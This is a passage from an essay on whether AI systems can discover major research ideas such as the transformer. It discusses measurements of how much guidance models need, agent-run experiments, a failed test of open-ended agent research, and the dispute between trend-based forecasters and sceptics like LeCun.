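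*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measured how much help current models need to find a particular new idea. In a procedure like Twenty Questions, a model asks multiple-choice questions about an unseen paper and gives each possible answer a probability. A helper that knows the paper picks the right answer, which counts as −log₂ p bits of help, where p is the probability the model gave it. An answer given 30% counts as 1.74 bits, and one given 1% counts as 6.64. If the help totals K bits, the same model choosing its own answers at random, according to those probabilities, would reach the idea with probability at least 2^−K.

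The study covered 87 prominent deep learning papers from May to September 2026. The best single model, Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits of information to find a paper's idea, and a mixture of three leading models needed 55.8. Picking five parts out of fifty takes only 21 bits. The difference is plausible because a research idea also includes what the parts are for and how they fit together. At 55.8 bits, the mixture's chance of finding the idea unaided is guaranteed to be at least about one in 63 quadrillion.

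The true chance could be much higher than this lower bound, because a cleverer set of questions would raise the estimate. Wen, Ma and Liang also warn against concluding that models cannot produce good ideas until the estimate rises a long way. A person can write a good novel with no realistic chance of writing *Middlemarch* word for word. Their figure is therefore much more relevant to predicting a specific design than to whether a machine could find some design that works.

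Automated search already helps within a fixed design. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent a budget of 24 experiments on a language model with about 100 million weights. When the agent chose experiments using predictions based on past results from the same system, its best improvement was on average 15.8% larger than without those results. With results from other systems, it was 11.6% larger. This work resembles Krizhevsky's year of tuning, the part of the 2012 breakthrough that machines now seem best able to take over.

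Open-ended research has gone less well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two cases are too few to estimate a general failure rate, and the models have improved since. Even so, the agents were better at carrying out experiments than at producing research that experts accept, as the prediction tests would lead one to expect.

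An automated search could also narrow over time. When Ajith and colleagues used models to generate a year of imaginary AI papers, the generated papers were less varied and less novel than those people wrote in the same period. AlexNet came from a part of the field that most researchers had abandoned, and a system that follows the bulk of the literature would have been unlikely to search there.

A larger version of the Kirgis study would be the most informative next step. If agents worked on fifty unpublished questions and the original researchers accepted most of the results, that would support those who expect machines to take over the search. It would also support them if an AI system proposed a combination and rival laboratories adopted it at full scale. If the gains came only from tuning, or disappeared when developers moved from small models to large ones, the sceptics would have the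 better case.

### Whether another idea of the transformer's size is needed

The current debate about the future of AI repeats the arguments above, with the transformer in place of backpropagation. LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). His opponents extrapolate from the measured trends, much in line with Sutton's general rule.

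The trend they cite most often is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that this length was doubling roughly every four months and that, if the trend held, AI could manage tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. The evaluation group METR put one model at 16 hours or more in the spring of 2026. Going from 16 hours to 80, or two working weeks, would take 2.3 doublings, which is about nine months at that rate.

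Experts who forecast the same progress have tended to be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists and people with strong records of prediction, whom it calls superforecasters. Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gave a median date for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters, provided it arrives before 2100. The report used a strict definition, under which AI must beat nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job. In another 2026 report, the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

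That record is evidence against sceptics' forecasts of near-term benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about their long-term forecasts, which nobody can score for decades, and no evidence about which designs will lead to breakthroughs. An expert can underestimate how quickly test scores will improve and still be right that a new idea will be necessary.

People who think a new idea is needed can cite Gundlach and colleagues, who attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct from the past decade to the move from LSTMs to transformers. If so, a trend measured over those years depended on one idea, and a forecaster who extends the trend assumes either that more such ideas will arrive or that none will be needed. Understanding AI drew a related lesson from AlexNet, that people should not become too attached to whatever currently works. It said there was at least a chance that the gains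 from scale would run out within a few years, and that the field would then need "stubborn nonconformists" again.

The best available defence of forecasting by trend is that trends continued through several changes of method, including the move to reasoning models, which needed little invention. If moderately important ideas keep arriving at a steady rate, a forecaster does not have to know what they are, just as an insurer can predict the number of house fires without knowing whose house will burn. This method can predict how much progress to expect and roughly when, but not which design will produce it.

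To settle the dispute, the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as an idea as big as the transformer. One possible measure is compute. The 2017 transformer needed at most a twentieth of an LSTM's compute, so a new design that cut compute at least twentyfold would qualify. LeCun's case would be stronger if transformers trained with ten times the compute fell short of their projected performance on long tasks, or if a different kind of system overtook them by that margin. The other side's case would be stronger if transformers trained by known methods could complete tasks lasting weeks by the end of 2027.

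Outsiders may struggle to tell which of these has happened. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it needs harder tasks to confirm that the trend has continued. The leading companies also publish few details of their designs, and a lab that found a replacement for the transformer would have commercial reasons to keep it secret.
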